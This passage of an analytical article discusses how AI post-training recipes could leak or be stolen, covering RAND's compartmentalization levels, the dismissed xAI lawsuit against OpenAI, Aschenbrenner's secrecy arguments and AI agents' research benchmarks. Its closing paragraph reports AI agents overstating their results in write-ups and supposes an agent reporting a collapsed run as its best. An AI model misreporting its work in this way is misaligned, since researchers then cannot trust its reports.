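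### What a thief would have gained from RLHF

RAND's report uses RLHF to illustrate what a stolen insight is worth. An adversary who obtained its core techniques before publication would have gained a way to make every language model they trained afterwards more useful, rather than a finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as an advantage that compounds from one generation to the next. They add that a stolen recipe helps only someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it. A thief without these might still sell it to someone who has them.

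This example seems to overstate the value of the core techniques alone. OpenAI published them in its papers and released some of the code, but outsiders still took three and a half years to reproduce the summarizer openly. Missing details were one reason for the delay, though not the only one. Someone who stole only the core techniques would have known less than a reader of the papers and would have lacked the same details.

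The DPO team's weak PPO models suggest that "engineering talent" also has to include experience with the particular method. Simpler methods require less of that experience and less computing power. Ai2 trained its 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO in ten hours on eight GPUs, so many more groups could use a stolen DPO recipe than a PPO one. The RAND researchers suggest that post-training insights may deserve particular attention because a small team could use them to improve a public model without training one from scratch. However, the simplicity of DPO also makes theft less necessary, since the loss, working code and several good datasets are already free.

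Know-how can also move legally, when the people who have it change jobs. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper with four others, later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, which was training dialogue models with RLHF by 2022. They already had what they had learned by doing the research, so they didn't have to work it out from published papers.

### Dividing a recipe among teams

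The main defense Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is compartmentalization, or limiting each person to the parts of a secret they need. They define five levels of security, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. In an invented example, Dr. Chen works on training data and needs to know how well a secret training recipe works with different mixes of data. At the third level, someone with access to the recipe writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques. At the fifth, her team and the recipe team work in separate shielded buildings, and she doesn't know who is on the other team.

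This would make a recipe harder to steal but also harder to debug. If Dr. Chen's summary covered only one learning rate, she could discard the better data mix, a risk that Ai2's Tülu 3 runs illustrate. Likewise, only someone who can compare the sampler and trainer programs can see the mismatch between them. The report acknowledges that the strictest separation is especially difficult because AI researchers often need to combine knowledge from several areas.

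The framework draws on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. They considered the risk from former employees serious even when the attacker is an amateur with a few days and at most $1,000. Former employees may not realize that something they know is secret, and they can disclose it by accident or to advance their careers. Most of the experts worked in security, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research, so their judgments are better evidence about how secrets get out than about what a recipient could do with them.

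### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over post-training methods, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026.

The amended complaint centered on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report published in Claims Journal, xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted secrets behind Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. xAI alleged that OpenAI knew its next ChatGPT update "could not compete" on complex reasoning, and that the company was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training techniques that Li understood.

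OpenAI responded that Li had never worked for it and that it had never acquired any xAI secrets. It called the lawsuit baseless and part of a campaign of harassment by Musk.

On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't file the same claims again. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. Lin wrote that a ruling for xAI could expose employers to liability whenever they asked candidates about their previous work, as they routinely do. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from any former xAI employee.

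The ruling ended the case in Lin's court, and no news outlet appears to have reported an appeal since. At the time, xAI had a separate lawsuit against Li, who denied wrongdoing.

Because Lin dismissed the case before trial, nobody established what Li's presentation contained or whether OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning. The case is therefore not evidence that a post-training recipe passed from one company to another, but it does show how hard it is for a company to prevent this through the courts. A job interview is a natural setting for explaining how a training method works, and the former employer has to show more than that the conversation took place.

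Low observability makes this harder still. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a subtle training trick as an example of an insight that is almost invisible from outside. If a rival's next model reasoned better, no one could tell from its answers whether the rival had copied a clipping limit or found it independently. A company would have even more trouble claiming an engineer's ability to diagnose failed runs as a trade secret, since the engineer may not be able to write down how they do it.

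### How much there is to steal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting algorithmic secrets in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that better algorithms make computing power about three times as effective each year. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead of their competitors if they kept their methods secret, a lead that could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. He also argued that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances but had extremely poor security. He said that employees talked about their work at parties and that a foreign competitor could hire someone who knew the secrets.

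Aschenbrenner still thought laboratories could protect their secrets. Thousands of people might know the basic idea behind an advance, but he guessed that only dozens at a given laboratory needed to know the key implementation details, and a company could vet and monitor that many people. He pointed to trading firms that keep their strategies secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour.

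This defense works better for PPO than for DPO. PPO depends on many details, so someone who has heard only the basic idea can't do much with it. With DPO, the basic idea is most of the method, so a company would have to monitor everyone who had heard it.

Others doubt that the laboratories have much worth stealing. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, even though their developers generally have less computing power. That would be surprising if the closed models depended on large algorithmic secrets. The history of post-training partly supports this view. DPO came from a university and Meta used it to train Llama 3, although Aschenbrenner called academia "surprisingly irrelevant" to progress at the frontier. DeepSeek published GRPO, and within about two months of DeepSeek-R1's release the DAPO team had beaten DeepSeek's reported score for the same base model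 and published its own method.

The size of the gap between open and closed models is imperfect evidence, however. Some open models learn from the outputs of closed ones, so a developer can narrow the gap without knowing how the closed model was trained. Benchmarks may also miss some of the closed models' strengths. And outsiders can't assess unpublished methods, such as whatever produced the PPO gains that people in industry told Lambert about.

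The disagreement is largely about how long a secret lasts. RAND's report cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months because of better algorithms. At that rate, a lead of $L$ months is worth a factor of

$$2^{L/8}$$

in computing power. A two-month lead is worth about 1.2 times as much computing power, an eight-month lead twice as much, and a two-year lead eight times as much. These are upper limits for secrets, because the estimate includes published improvements that everyone can use. It also covers models only up to 2023 and may not hold for post-training, where a single method can turn a text predictor into a usable assistant.

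Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026. Chinese laboratories remained competitive, as he had feared, but this doesn't show that secrets leaked, because independent discovery and training on other models' outputs could also have kept them competitive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to its own algorithmic innovations.

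### AI agents as a source of know-how

A group that obtains a recipe might no longer need experienced people to make it work if AI agents can do the debugging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them without human help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

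The 79% score for monitoring runs is the most relevant of these figures, because monitoring is close to the skill that newcomers to PPO lacked. It probably overstates how well the agents would do for an outsider, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate and can give the agents internal code and documentation. Budget also matters, because Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that coding agents can cost as much as $23,000 per researcher per day. The low score for code that runs models is also a problem for reinforcement learning, because the mismatch between sampler and trainer starts in that kind of code.

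*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether agents could invent a training method. Epoch AI asked the agents to match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced it. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

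Inventing a method is harder than copying one, so these scores are weak evidence about an agent's ability to use a stolen recipe. Epoch AI also tested two newer models with prior knowledge of the technique. They did better but didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that knowledge of a method is not enough for an agent either.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) points the same way with a broader test. It gave agents 45 tasks from AI research and development, each with a working baseline to improve, and measured how much of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score each agent covered. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, averaging 29.7%, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks. These low percentages are hard to interpret because a perfect score can be impossible. For example, no language model can predict ordinary text with zero loss. Human experts might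 also cover only a small part of the distance.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents make progress mainly on tasks where success is easy to verify. Reproduction of a known result is often easy to verify. An agent rewriting OpenAI's 2019 program could compare its learning curves with the originals after every change, as Huang's team did, and try many more fixes than a person could. Agents should therefore be more useful for copying a recipe than for inventing one.

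They are less dependable when the measured score is misleading. An agent told to maximize reward could reasonably report one of Huang's two collapsed summarization runs as its best. Epoch AI's agents also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a newcomer with an agent's report would still have to read the trained model's outputs.
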